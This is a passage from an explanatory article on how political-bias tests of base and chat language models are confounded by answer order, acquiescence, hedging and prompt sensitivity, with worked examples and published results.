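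A loss of this size does not necessarily distort the result. The model in the earlier example agrees with 60 per cent of left-wing statements and 40 per cent of right-wing ones, so it scores −0.2, a mild left lean. (The paper's text describes the subtraction in the bias formula the other way round, but the printed equation matches the paper's scale.) If the detector loses half of the replies at random, the expected score is still −0.2, but with more uncertainty.

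The total score would also stay the same in some cases where the detector misses more of one kind of answer than the other. Suppose a model agrees with 50 out of 100 left-wing statements and 50 out of 100 right-wing ones, and the detector recognises every "I agree" but misses half of the disagreements, which tend to be longer and messier. The detector then counts 50 agreements and 25 disagreements on each side. The bias score is 0.33 on both sides, so the total is still zero.

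Lost replies bias the score when the loss rate depends on a statement's politics. The same model might, for example, tend to reject right-wing statements with rambling op-eds that the detector can't classify, but reject left-wing statements in a plain sentence. If the test loses half of the model's disagreements with right-wing statements but no other replies, the score becomes +0.17, a right lean that the full set of replies doesn't have. The opposite pattern would produce a false left lean. Nobody seems to have checked the discarded base-model replies for this.

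The score also depends on how one counts replies with no clear position. In the −0.2 example with half the replies missing, counting the missing ones as neutral would change the score to −0.1. If the missing replies did contain opinions that the detector failed to recognise, the full score could be anywhere from −0.6 to +0.4. The team's confidence intervals don't cover this possibility, because they come from resampling the replies, which shows only how much the score might vary by chance. The intervals were already much wider for the base models than for the chat versions.

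The base models' central scores therefore describe only the replies that could be classified, which were a minority or small majority of the total. The evidence for a leftward shift in the chat versions is stronger, because those models answer more reliably and the shift appears under different openings. However, the scores don't show how much of the shift is a change in politics and how much is a change in the ability to answer.

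### Showing a base model how to answer

A researcher can make bad replies less likely instead of throwing them away. A base model continues patterns, so one way to get a "yes" or "no" is to show it a long list of questions with "yes" or "no" after each. The difficulty is that the answers in the list also express political views. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, dealt with this by using real people's answers from across the political spectrum.

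Their data came from Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that helps voters compare candidates. The prompt contains 60 policy questions with the answers of one politician, followed by one of seven statements about values. The model has to predict the politician's answer to the last statement. The researchers repeated this for the 192 members of the Swiss parliament in their data, and compared the average prediction with what the politicians had really said:

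$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i(\text{yes})}{p_i(\text{yes}) + p_i(\text{no})} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to an answer for politician $i$, and $A_i$ is 1 if that politician agreed and 0 otherwise. A positive score means the model predicts too much agreement, and zero means it matches the parliament's average.

The team compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 7B. Without the 60 examples, "yes" and "no" were usually not among the base models' ten most probable next tokens, so the researchers could not calculate a score. With them, the Llama base models gave usable answers, but OLMo's base version answered "no" all 1,222 times. Its chat version answered "no" 1,156 times and "yes" 66 times. OLMo's scores therefore reflect a tendency to answer "no" and are almost no evidence of its politics.

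The effect of tuning on Llama varied by statement. The table gives the bias in percentage points for three statements where agreement is normally the conservative answer.

| Statement | 8B, base → chat | 70B, base → chat |
|---|---|---|
| Children do best with one parent at home full-time | +17.7 → −28.9 | +21.0 → −26.5 |
| Punishing criminals matters more than reintegrating them | −3.6 → −26.4 | −2.9 → −18.8 |
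| The innocent have nothing to fear from state security measures | +12.3 → +31.5 | +8.2 → 0.0 |

The largest change was on childcare. About 30 per cent of the politicians agreed with that statement. The 8B base model gave agreement an average probability of nearly 48 per cent, and the chat version about 1 per cent, even though the prompts included the answers of many conservative politicians. Both chat versions also moved left on crime, while the 8B model moved right on state security. When Haller and colleagues sorted all seven statements by political side, only GPT-3.5, which they tested without a base version, had a mostly liberal pattern. They found no systematic liberal or conservative bias in the other models, base or chat. Seven statements are too few to rule out the leftward shift that Faulborn and colleagues found, but the results suggest that its size depends a lot on the issues.

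The base models were also stable here. Across 50 paraphrases of each statement, the bias of the Llama base models varied by between 4 and 5 points, against roughly 15 for the chat versions. That seems to contradict the large swings of Llama 2 7B, but the base models may have varied little because their predictions stayed near the middle. The 70B base model gave "yes" an average probability of 55 per cent, and most of its predictions were close to that. Its chat version averaged 50 per cent but made much more confident predictions in both directions. In line with this explanation, the base models were about as stable when the examples contained random answers as when they contained the politicians' real ones, so the examples mainly taught them the format.

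Hedging can also make the base models look unbiased. The politicians split fairly evenly on most of the statements, so a model that gives every answer a probability of 50 per cent will usually be close to their average. Based on the published majorities, such a model would have an average bias of 11.6 points, ignoring direction. The 8B base model scored 12.8 and the 70B base model 9.2. They predicted 49 and 55 per cent of individual answers correctly, less than the 62 per cent they would have reached by always choosing the more common answer. The chat versions reached 64 and 84 per cent. The base models were following the pattern of the questionnaire, mostly without inferring the politician's views.

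A more basic limit is that this method measures how a model completes somebody else's questionnaire, and the last example in the list strongly influenced the answer. Haller and colleagues accept that bias, as they define it, depends on context, and they doubt that a model has a single inherent bias. That seems about right for a base model, which has no default character.

### Matched tests in 2026

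Few researchers appear to have given political questionnaires to matched base and chat models in 2026, partly because of the problems above. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) reports that Labat and colleagues (2026) tried surveys on base models and concluded that they could not assess the models' bias that way, because the answers changed too much with the wording. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) puts political typology questions to models from several stages of training, including Olmo 3, but it scores how often a model sides with the opinion the user has just expressed, which measures flattery rather than a left or right lean.

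*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their chat versions. It replaced the questionnaire with 4,600 social media posts by politicians from governing and opposition parties in 23 countries. For each post, the model answered five differently worded multiple-choice questions about whether it supported the post's position, choosing "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "not sure".

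| | Neutral answers, base → chat | Agreement across wordings, base → chat | Agreement without neutral or unsure answers, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 11.4% | 56.9% → 61.7% | 70.1% → 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% → 22.1% | 60.8% → 49.5% | 67.8% → 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% → 16.2% | 56.5% → 54.2% | 63.0% → 70.3% |

The base models almost never chose "neutral". This is some evidence against the idea that their central scores on other tests come from moderate opinions, since a moderate respondent should sometimes choose it. In Faulborn and colleagues' formula, neutral answers pull a score towards zero, so if tuning also made their models more neutral, the leftward shift happened despite that effect.

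Base and chat models differ surprisingly little in consistency. The base versions of Gemma and Qwen gave consistent answers slightly or considerably more often than the chat versions, but not once the researchers excluded neutral and unsure answers. These figures can make a base model look better than it is, because one that picked "support" every time would be perfectly consistent. Osman and colleagues did find a chat model, the Israeli DictaLM, that never opposed any party's posts. They report which parties the chat models favoured but not which ones the base versions favoured, so the study doesn't show whether tuning moved the models left.

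Newer work also complicates the finding that chat models lean left. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave the Smartvote questionnaire to 66 models and found the familiar pattern, in which the models agreed most with left-wing politicians and steadily less with those further right. But when Barmettler asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, the left lean largely disappeared. Two of the models voted "no" on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. OLMo's tendency to answer "no" is an extreme case of a pattern also found in far more capable models. If a chat model's lean depends this much on the test, so does the distance between it and its base version.

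Lerner and Yvon avoided asking the models anything. They took election manifestos and parliamentary speeches and measured how well each model predicts them, using the same quantity that pretraining minimises. For a text $t$ with $C$ characters, the cost in bits per character is

$$\text{BPC}(t) = -\frac{1}{C}\log_2 P(t).$$

A lower number means the model predicts the text better. The test requires no instructions, so it produces no invalid answers and is identical for a base model and its chat version. The researchers ran it on five such pairs from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

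For each of ten languages, Lerner and Yvon ranked five families of parties by how well a model predicted their manifestos, and gave 4 points for first place down to 0 for last. Social democrats averaged between 3.0 and 3.3 points in the base models, and nationalist and radical right parties between 0.4 and 0.7. The chat versions produced almost the same ranking. On a separate set of speeches from the European Parliament, the correlation between base and chat models was 0.99. They conclude that this kind of unfairness comes from pretraining and that tuning hardly changes it.

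The ranking doesn't follow the left-right order, though. Conservative parties came second, with 2.4 to 2.6 points, ahead of the parties to the left of the social democrats, which scored 1.8 to 2.2. The base models predict text from the two big traditional party families better than text from smaller or more radical ones. They may have seen more text from the big parties, or more text that sounds like them, and a nationalist manifesto might use rarer words. A model can also predict a speech well without tending to agree with it.

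## Whose poll answers do base models resemble once answer order is controlled?

Pollsters publish people's answers along with their income, religion and politics, so researchers can check which group a model's answers most resemble. In the first large study of this kind, base models' answers were closest to those of moderate Americans with low incomes. Later work on answer order suggests this match has little to do with politics.

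### Reading an opinion from option letters

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. One question is how much a lack of regulation of major corporations contributes to economic inequality. The prompt contains the question, options from A ("a great deal") to D ("not at all") plus E ("refused"), and the word "Answer:".

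The researchers take the probability the model gives each option letter as the next token, drop "refused" and every token that isn't an option letter, and rescale the rest to add up to 1. Suppose options A to E get 0.24, 0.12, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.04, where E is "refused", and other tokens get the remaining 0.48. The model's opinion distribution over A to D is then 50, 25, 12.5 and 12.5 per cent. The discarded part can be large, because the option letters' average share of the total probability varied between models and was as low as about 30 per cent.

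To compare a model $m$ with a group $g$ on a question with $N$ ordered options, the researchers use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \left| F_m(i) - F_g(i) \right|, \qquad \text{Alignment} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}.$$

Here $F(i)$ is the share of answers that fall among the first $i$ options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" scores 0. Each group's final score is the average over all the questions.

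### The groups that base models matched

Four of the nine models were base models: OpenAI's ada (350 million parameters) and davinci (175 billion), and AI21 Labs' j1-grande (17 billion) and j1-jumbo (178 billion). The researchers relied on the companies' descriptions of the models and warn that j1-grande may have had some instruction tuning. The table shows how closely the base models align with five ideological groups, next to text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained with human feedback.

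| | ada | davinci | j1-grande | j1-jumbo | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.805 | 0.797 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.800 | 0.796 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.810 | 0.814 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.792 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.780 | 0.785 | 0.711 |

All four base models were closest to moderates, to people with family incomes below $30,000, and to people who didn't finish high school. Among religious groups, Santurkar and colleagues report the best match with Protestants and Roman Catholics, but people who described their religion as "nothing in particular" scored about as high, so the models don't especially resemble religious people. The researchers suggest that the base models resemble each other because developers trained them all on snapshots of the internet,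 which draw on similar pools of writers.

OpenAI's tuned models, especially the later ones, were relatively closer to liberal, well-educated and high-income people. But text-davinci-003 was less like every group, including liberals, than any of the base models were, and it was further from conservatives than from liberals. It typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one answer, while people within each group disagree. AI21's tuned model had much the same profile as the base models.

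The differences between groups are also small. For each base model, the gap between the best and worst ideological match was about 0.03 or less. On a four-option question, that is less than a tenth of the distance between adjacent answers.

The base models gave "refused" between 13 and 21 per cent of the probability they put on the answer options, while 1.5 per cent of human respondents chose it. This was an early sign that the models weren't answering like people. A model that spread its probability evenly over four opinions and a refusal would give "refused" 20 per cent.

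*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to surveys from many countries, but its main results come from a single chat model, so they don't show how a base model would answer.

### How much of an answer comes from the letter A?

Pew's polls usually list the options in a fixed order, so a model that favours the letter A will appear to hold whatever opinion comes first. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measured this effect in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023). Their 2024 revision covers 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. The base models include GPT-2, GPT-3, Pythia, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the tuned ones include GPT-4.

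They used 25 questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau questionnaire. It asks for facts about a person, such as sex, income, health insurance, and whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months. The Bureau has answers from about 3.2 million people, so we know how people's answers to each question are distributed. For example, answers on sex are split almost evenly, while most people answer "no" to the question about giving birth.

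The researchers describe the spread with normalised entropy. For a question with $k$ options whose probabilities are $p_1, \dots, p_k$, it is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i.$$

Normalized entropy is 0 if all the probability is on one answer and 1 if every answer is equally likely. With the options in their usual order, each base model had a similar entropy on nearly every question, even though the entropy of the census answers varied widely. Larger models had higher entropy, which on its own might suggest that they represent a more diverse population.

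To find out what was going on, the researchers put each question to each model with the options in every possible order, up to 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options and up to 50 for OpenAI's models, which cost money to query. The letters stayed in alphabetical order while the answers moved. They define A-bias as

$$\text{A-bias} = \bar{P}(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k},$$

where $\bar{P}(\text{A})$ is the probability of choosing A, averaged over all the orders. A model that always responds to the content would have an A-bias of zero, because each answer carries the label A equally often. The average probability of each *answer* over all the orders is the adjusted response.

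Suppose a question has one liberal and one conservative answer, and a model gives the liberal answer a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives the liberal answer an adjusted probability of (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55. The answer that comes first is labelled A, so A gets 0.8 when it is the liberal answer and 0.7 when it is the conservative one. Its average probability is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, and the A-bias is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Order therefore shifts the liberal answer's probability from 0.5 by 25 points in either direction, while content shifts it by only 5. A researcher who used only one order would report a strong liberal or a strong conservative opinion, depending on which answer came first.

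All 43 models had substantial A-bias, and tuned models had about as much as base models. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. The researchers suggest that small models may be unable to answer multiple-choice questions in this format.

Because A was always the first option in this test, the measure combines a preference for the letter with a preference for the top of the list. In a separate experiment on base models, the researchers shuffled the letters and positions independently. Both preferences appeared on most questions, but the preference for the letter was usually stronger, possibly because the word "A" often starts English sentences. To test this explanation, the researchers relabelled option B as "I", which starts sentences even more often, and the small models then favoured "I". With less distinctive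 labels such as R, S and N, the preference for particular letters weakened somewhat, but the models relied more on position.

### What remains after averaging

After adjustment, base models of every size gave each answer about the same probability on every question, so their normalised entropy was close to 1.

If a model's choice depends only on letters and positions, averaging over the answer orders must give a uniform result, because each answer appears in each position equally often. A model that always picked "no" on the question about giving birth, wherever "no" appeared, would still have an entropy of 0 after adjustment. So a nearly uniform adjusted response means that the content of the options had little net effect on the choice. The census questions show this most clearly, since an even split on whether someone gave birth in the past year can't be a moderate opinion.

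Tuned models' answers were less uniform than base models' answers, but not consistently closer to the census. Tuning clearly brought answers closer to the census only in models above about 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

The pattern doesn't seem to depend on one prompt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the test on the openly available models with eight other prompts, including an interview format and questions that addressed the model as "you", and got similar results. They also had models fill in the whole census questionnaire, one answer after another, and trained a classifier that could tell the completed forms from real ones more than 90 per cent of the time for every model.

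### Why a uniform answerer looks moderate

Suppose a question has two answers, and 85 per cent of liberals, 55 per cent of moderates and 25 per cent of conservatives choose the liberal one. A model that gives each answer 50 per cent regardless of the question is 35 points from the liberals, 5 from the moderates and 25 from the conservatives, so its alignment scores are 0.65, 0.95 and 0.75. It looks moderate because the moderates happen to be the most evenly split group. If the conservatives were the most evenly split, the same model would look conservative.

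The general rule is easiest to see with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. For a group with answer distribution $G$ and a uniform distribution $U$ over $k$ options,

$$\mathrm{KL}(G \,\|\, U) = \log k - H(G),$$

where $H(G)$ is the group's entropy before normalisation. The only thing about the group that matters is how evenly its members are split. The Wasserstein distance also takes the order of the options into account, so the rule is not exact for the Pew polls, but a strong correlation remains.

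A model can be closest to the most evenly split groups even if its own answers aren't uniform. For example, a model might give 75 per cent to whichever of two answers comes first, with the liberal answer first on half of the questions. Its distance would then average 25 points from a group that always splits 55 to 45, and 40 points from a group that always splits 90 to 10. This may be why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that alignment tracked the groups' entropy both before and after adjustment.

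When they ran the Pew polls on the openly available models, every model's answers were closer to a uniform distribution than to those of any of the 60 demographic groups. Among the income, ideological and religious groups, the most evenly split were low-income people, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that the base models had matched in the earlier study. People aged 65 and over and widowed people were the furthest from uniform in their categories, and Santurkar and colleagues had singled them out as poorly represented by all the models. Near-uniform answers could therefore explain both the best and the worst matches, which makes the "moderate" result very weak evidence that base models hold moderate opinions.

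Santurkar and colleagues had tried to rule out an effect of answer order by repeating their study with the options shuffled. All four base models still matched moderates best, with scores between 0.800 and 0.811. But they used only one random order per question, and a model that ignored the content would also have passed this check, because its answers would look closest to those of the most evenly split group in any order.

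The case against the original result is incomplete because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues explained the match for ada, davinci and the two j1 models without measuring those models' adjusted poll answers. They left OpenAI's models out of the poll experiment because of the cost, and they didn't test AI21's models at all. The high refusal figures make it likely that the explanation applies to these models, but they don't prove it.

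With the options shuffled, all four base models were also slightly closer to conservatives than to liberals, by 0.009 to 0.018. That could look like a faint right lean. A newer study provides a useful comparison, because it reports how far a uniform distribution is from several political groups. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, used 59 four-option questions from one of the same Pew polls, on economic inequality. Converting their distances to the alignment scale gives these scores for an answerer with no opinions:

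| Group | Alignment of a uniform answerer |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 0.818 |
| Very liberal | 0.744 |
| Democrats | 0.763 |
| Republicans | 0.832 |
| Very conservative | 0.834 |

On these questions about economic inequality, a model that chose every answer equally often would resemble conservatives more than liberals, because Democrats and very liberal people largely agree with one another while Republicans and very conservative people are more divided. The other polls may differ, but a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 in favour of conservatives is evidence of a right lean only if it exceeds the gap that such a model would show on the same questions.

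Uniform answers are a worse explanation for the liberal tilt of text-davinci-003, which was extremely confident and, after the shuffle, still closer to liberals (0.708) than to conservatives (0.661). Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the reported shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups could also come from systematic biases. They may be right about some tuned models, but in their poll experiment the three most heavily trained chat models were exceptions to the entropy pattern before adjustment. The liberal shift that the original study found in OpenAI's later tuned models is more likely to be real than the moderate politics it found in the base models.

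### Order and wording in Llama 2

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how these habits affect answers to opinion questions. The researchers rewrote Pew questions in ways known to shift people's answers, and sampled 50 answers to each version. Three of their nine models were base models, the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2. They also tested the three matching chat models and Solar, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2 70B.

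Reversing the order of the options affected all three base models. On average, the effect favoured whichever option came first, by 25 points for the 7B model, 46 for the 13B and 5 for the 70B. People also tend to favour the top of a written list. In the chat versions the effect was about −10, −9 and close to zero, so the two smaller models tended to avoid the first option. This differs from the census study, where tuned models had about as much A-bias as base models. The two studies used different questions and measures, so the effect of tuning on order bias may depend on the material.

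Another test replaced "allow" with "forbid". One original question asks whether it's good for American universities to accept international students, and the new version asks whether universities should be forbidden from accepting them. Both have "yes" as option A and "no" as option B. Someone with a settled view who answers "no" to the first should answer "yes" to the second. The researchers took the share of "no" answers to the original and subtracted the share of "yes" answers to the new version. People are usually more reluctant to forbid something than to say they wouldn't allow it, so a human sample would give a positive number. The base models scored about −60, −55 and −42.

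These effects are very large, and a preference for option A would produce them. A model that chose A 80 per cent of the time, whatever the question, would answer "no" to the original wording 20 per cent of the time and "yes" to the "forbid" version 80 per cent of the time, for a score of −60. It would appear to support both accepting international students and banning them. None of the three chat models showed a significant effect on this test.

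A third test makes it less likely, at least for the two smaller models, that the preference is for the word "yes" rather than the letter A. It checked for acquiescence by rewording neutral questions as leading ones. For example, a question about whether the country had become more united or more divided became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now…?" The first option was A in both versions, so a constant preference for A cancels out when they are compared. When A meant "yes", the 7B model chose it only 2 points more often, the 13B model 12 points less often, and the 70B model 7 points more often. These base models therefore had no common habit of agreeing, even though they belong to the same family.

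A habit of agreeing could have distorted the political compass scores of BERT and RoBERTa. But we can't assume that an untested base model has such a habit, or that it would push the score in a particular direction. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current tuned models also vary, with some strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no".

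The chat models were more stable in some ways, but typing errors and scrambled letters, which people can mostly read past, usually affected them more than they affected the base models. When a disturbance affected both versions of a model, the effect was larger in the chat version in 23 of 29 cases.

### What averaging can hide

Adjusted responses are much better evidence than answers in a single order, but they can make a real preference look smaller than it is. Suppose a base model would choose the liberal answer 70 per cent of the time if order had no effect, and that a strong preference for the first option multiplies an answer's odds by 20 when it comes first and divides them by 20 when it comes second. The model then chooses the liberal answer 98 per cent of the time in one order and 10 per cent in the other. The average is 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from a model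 with no preference. Averaging the log odds instead would recover the original 70 per cent, if the two effects do combine in this way.

Entropy is also poorly suited to detecting a weak lean. A split of 55 to 45 has a normalised entropy of 0.993 and a split of 60 to 40 has one of 0.971, so both would look very close to 1 on a chart. Entropy also doesn't show political direction. A model that favoured the liberal answer by 55 to 45 on a thousand questions would have a small but very consistent left lean. It would have the same entropy as a model with no overall lean that favoured the liberal answer on half of the questions and the conservative answer on the other half, by the same margin. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to label the political side of each answer and average the adjusted responses by side. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues were asking whether models resemble human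 populations, and they didn't do this.

At least for these models and this format, the adjusted results rule out the strong, stable opinions that a single answer order can seem to show, but not a weak lean.

### Newer models and answers without letters

Most of the base models in these studies are old, and many are small. In 2026, Grief-Albert and colleagues tested three newer ones: Qwen3 14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, each with a chat counterpart. They avoided answer-order effects by not showing the models the options. They gave each base model a transcript in which an interviewer asks the poll question, and the model continued it with the participant's reply. The researchers collected 100 replies per question and had another language model match each one to Pew's options. That model agreed with a human annotator on 74 per cent of a sample of 200, with a kappa of 0.66. About 80 per cent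 of the base models' replies were usable.

The table shows the distance between each model's answers and those of the American public when the model isn't told to answer as a particular kind of person. Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions equal, regardless of how far apart the old and new answers are. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

| | Total variation, base → chat | Wasserstein distance, base → chat |
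|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.237 → 0.447 | 0.398 → 0.648 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.236 → 0.290 | 0.386 → 0.426 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.253 → 0.429 | 0.389 → 0.647 |
| Uniform answers | 0.251 | 0.547 |

The base models' answers were closer to the public's than those of their chat versions, by both total variation and Wasserstein distance. Compared with uniform answers, they were almost equally close to the public's by total variation, but 27 to 29 per cent closer by Wasserstein distance. The base models tended to choose options near the ones the public chose, without matching the exact share for each option.

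This is some evidence that newer base models respond to the content of a poll question. It isn't conclusive, because a model that usually gave mild answers could also beat a uniform distribution on the Wasserstein measure by avoiding the extremes. The matching step could also make answers look milder, since the researchers told the matching model not to infer a stronger answer than the reply stated. Comparing the models with a baseline that always picks the middle options would help separate the two explanations.

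The same study suggests that a base model can seem to have fewer opinions when researchers read its option-letter probabilities than when it writes a reply. The researchers also tested the letter method on Qwen3 base models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. The 8B model did best, while the 14B model's error was close to that of uniform answers, perhaps because it had a stronger preference for certain answer positions. But the 14B model's free-text replies were noticeably closer to the public on the Wasserstein measure.

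The researchers also had the models predict the public's answers directly, by completing a list of percentages. All three base models did better than the uniform distribution, with total variation between 0.194 and 0.235. They had evidently picked up something about American opinion in pretraining, but being able to predict the public's answers doesn't mean a model leans left or right.

These results don't show which side the newer models' default answers favour, because Grief-Albert and colleagues compared those answers only with the public as a whole. They used Democrats' and Republicans' answers only to judge replies written in the voice of a Democrat or a Republican. Finding a lean would require comparing the default answers with each party's, then checking whether the difference is larger than it would be for a model that gave every option equal probability.

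## Is a score near the centre a moderate opinion or noise?

Base models score near the centre on most political questionnaires. The score averages many answers, so very different sets of answers can produce it. Pollsters have the same problem with people. *Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why a survey might class a voter as moderate: the voter really has moderate views, pays little attention to politics or to the survey, or has views that don't fit on a single line from liberal to conservative. A language model can also score near the centre by agreeing with everything.

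### Four ways to score zero

On the Political Compass, which has no neutral option, someone with moderate opinions mostly answers "agree" or "disagree" and seldom "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". They give much the same answers when asked again, and they switch between agreeing and disagreeing when a statement is reworded to mean the opposite.

Someone with strong left-wing and right-wing views might want a much larger welfare state and longer prison sentences. They would give the same firm answers each time, and those answers would follow a pattern by topic. Their total score would be near zero only because the right-wing answers cancel the left-wing ones.

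A model's answers can also be unrelated to the statements. If it picks at random, its answer to the same statement changes from one run to the next. If it always picks the option with a certain letter or position, as models with a strong A-bias nearly do, its answers look consistent until someone shuffles the options.

Finally, a model that agrees with everything scores zero on a test with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements. The contradiction is visible in its individual answers, where it agrees both that taxes on the rich are too high and that they are too low.

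Rozado writes that a central score can come from varied views that cancel out or from consistently moderate ones, and that the base models' scores appear to come from cancelling. The example of real moderation is DepolarizingGPT, a version of GPT-3.5 that Rozado fine-tuned on texts meant to combine left-wing and right-wing perspectives. But random answers also cancel out, and the base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from random ones. To show that these models held strong opinions on both sides, we would need to know that they gave the same answer to the same statement each time, and the paper doesn't report answers to individual statements.

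### How far can chance move a score?

A simplified test shows how much a score can move by chance. It has 30 statements and two permitted answers, "agree" and "disagree". An answer counts as +1 if it favours the right and −1 if it favours the left, and the score is ten times the average, so it runs from −10 to 10. A model that answers by coin toss has an expected score of zero. The standard deviation, which measures how far its scores typically stray from zero, is

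$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 1.8 \ \text{ for one run}, \qquad \frac{10}{\sqrt{10 \times 30}} \approx 0.6 \ \text{ for the average of ten runs}.$$

In a single run, this model scores at least 2 points from the centre 36 per cent of the time, so a score of −1.5 from one run is no real evidence of a left lean. An average of −1.5 over ten runs would be 2.6 standard deviations from zero, which is hard to attribute to chance.

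Debevc and colleagues calculated that random answers to the real Political Compass produce scores with a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis. The standard deviations are therefore about 2.0 and 1.2 points for one run, or 0.6 and 0.4 for the average of ten.

Random variation can also make a small lean hard to detect. A model with a real lean of −0.5 on the simplified test would usually score within the range expected from random answers, even after ten runs. A model with a score in that range may therefore have no lean or a small one.

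### How a habit of agreeing becomes a lean

A score can be too far from zero for chance and still have nothing to do with politics. Take a model that agrees with every statement 80 per cent of the time, whatever it says, and a test where 60 per cent of the statements are right-wing. On right-wing statements, the model's average answer is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 towards the right. On left-wing statements, it is 0.6 towards the left. The overall mean is

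$$0.6 \times 0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.12$$

on a scale from −1 to 1. That is 1.2 points to the right on the −10 to 10 scale, from a model with no political preference. In general, if the model agrees with a share $a$ of all statements and a share $r$ of them is right-wing, the mean is $(2a-1)(2r-1)$. It is zero when $r$ is one half, however strong the habit. If most of the statements were left-wing, the same model would appear to lean left.

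Survey researchers call this habit acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that the effect is about 10 per cent in people, and tested five chat models for it using questions about legal texts. Braun concluded that in English the models were biased towards answering "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

The published counts can also be read as showing a surplus of "yes" in four of the five models. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so the two shares of "yes" should total 100 per cent. They total 98 per cent for GPT-4o, but between 120 and 130 per cent for the other four models. Braun found a surplus of "no" by comparing each format with a question that offered two named options, and a preference for the option in one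 position, such as the first, could have affected that comparison.

Braun also objects to the leading questions that Tjuatja and colleagues put to Llama 2, because "yes" can be an ambiguous answer to "Wouldn't you agree…?" The small, inconsistent effects they found in the base models are therefore weak evidence about acquiescence.

### Why repeating a test doesn't remove the effect of its wording

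Repeated runs average out the randomness in how a model picks its answers, but they don't remove an effect that is the same in every run. On the 30-statement test, repetition makes the agreeing model's false right lean look more certain, because its expected score of 1.2 is 2.6 standard errors from zero after ten runs and about 8 after a hundred.

Debevc and colleagues separate the two sources of variation. If $C$ is the score on one axis and $s$ is the exact form of the prompt, including its wording, language and order of options, then

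$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid s)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big).$$

The term after the equals sign is sampling noise, which is how much the score varies when the same prompt runs again. The last term is prompt sensitivity, which is how much the average score changes from one prompt to another. Running one prompt ten times divides the sampling noise by ten but doesn't change the prompt sensitivity. If the standard deviation were 1.8 points for sampling noise and 1.5 for prompt sensitivity, ten runs of a single prompt would still leave a typical error of 1.6 points. Ten runs with a different prompt each time would reduce it to about 0.7.

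The base version of Llama 2 7B appeared to lean left with one opening line and right with another. Repeating the test a thousand times with either line would have made a researcher very confident of the lean it produced. Faulborn and colleagues averaged over several openings, but they concede that a different set might give a more valid measure.

Removing the randomness from sampling doesn't help much either. At a temperature of zero, a model always gives its most probable answer, so repeated runs are identical. But Debevc and colleagues found that lowering the temperature left the total variation roughly unchanged for the four largest models they tested. Less of it came from sampling and more from the prompt.

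### Checks that tell the cases apart

Researchers can distinguish a moderate opinion from noise by changing a question and checking whether the answer changes as it should. The table shows how idealised respondents would answer.

| | Moderate opinions | Strong views that cancel | Random answers | Always the same position | Agrees with everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Same | Same | Varies | Same | Same |
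| Paraphrase the statement | Same | Same | Varies | Same | Same |
| Negate or reverse the statement | Reverses | Reverses | Varies | Does not reverse | Does not reverse |
| Shuffle the options | Same | Same | Varies | Changes | Same |
| Strength of the answers | Mild | Strong | Mixed | Depends on the position | Any |

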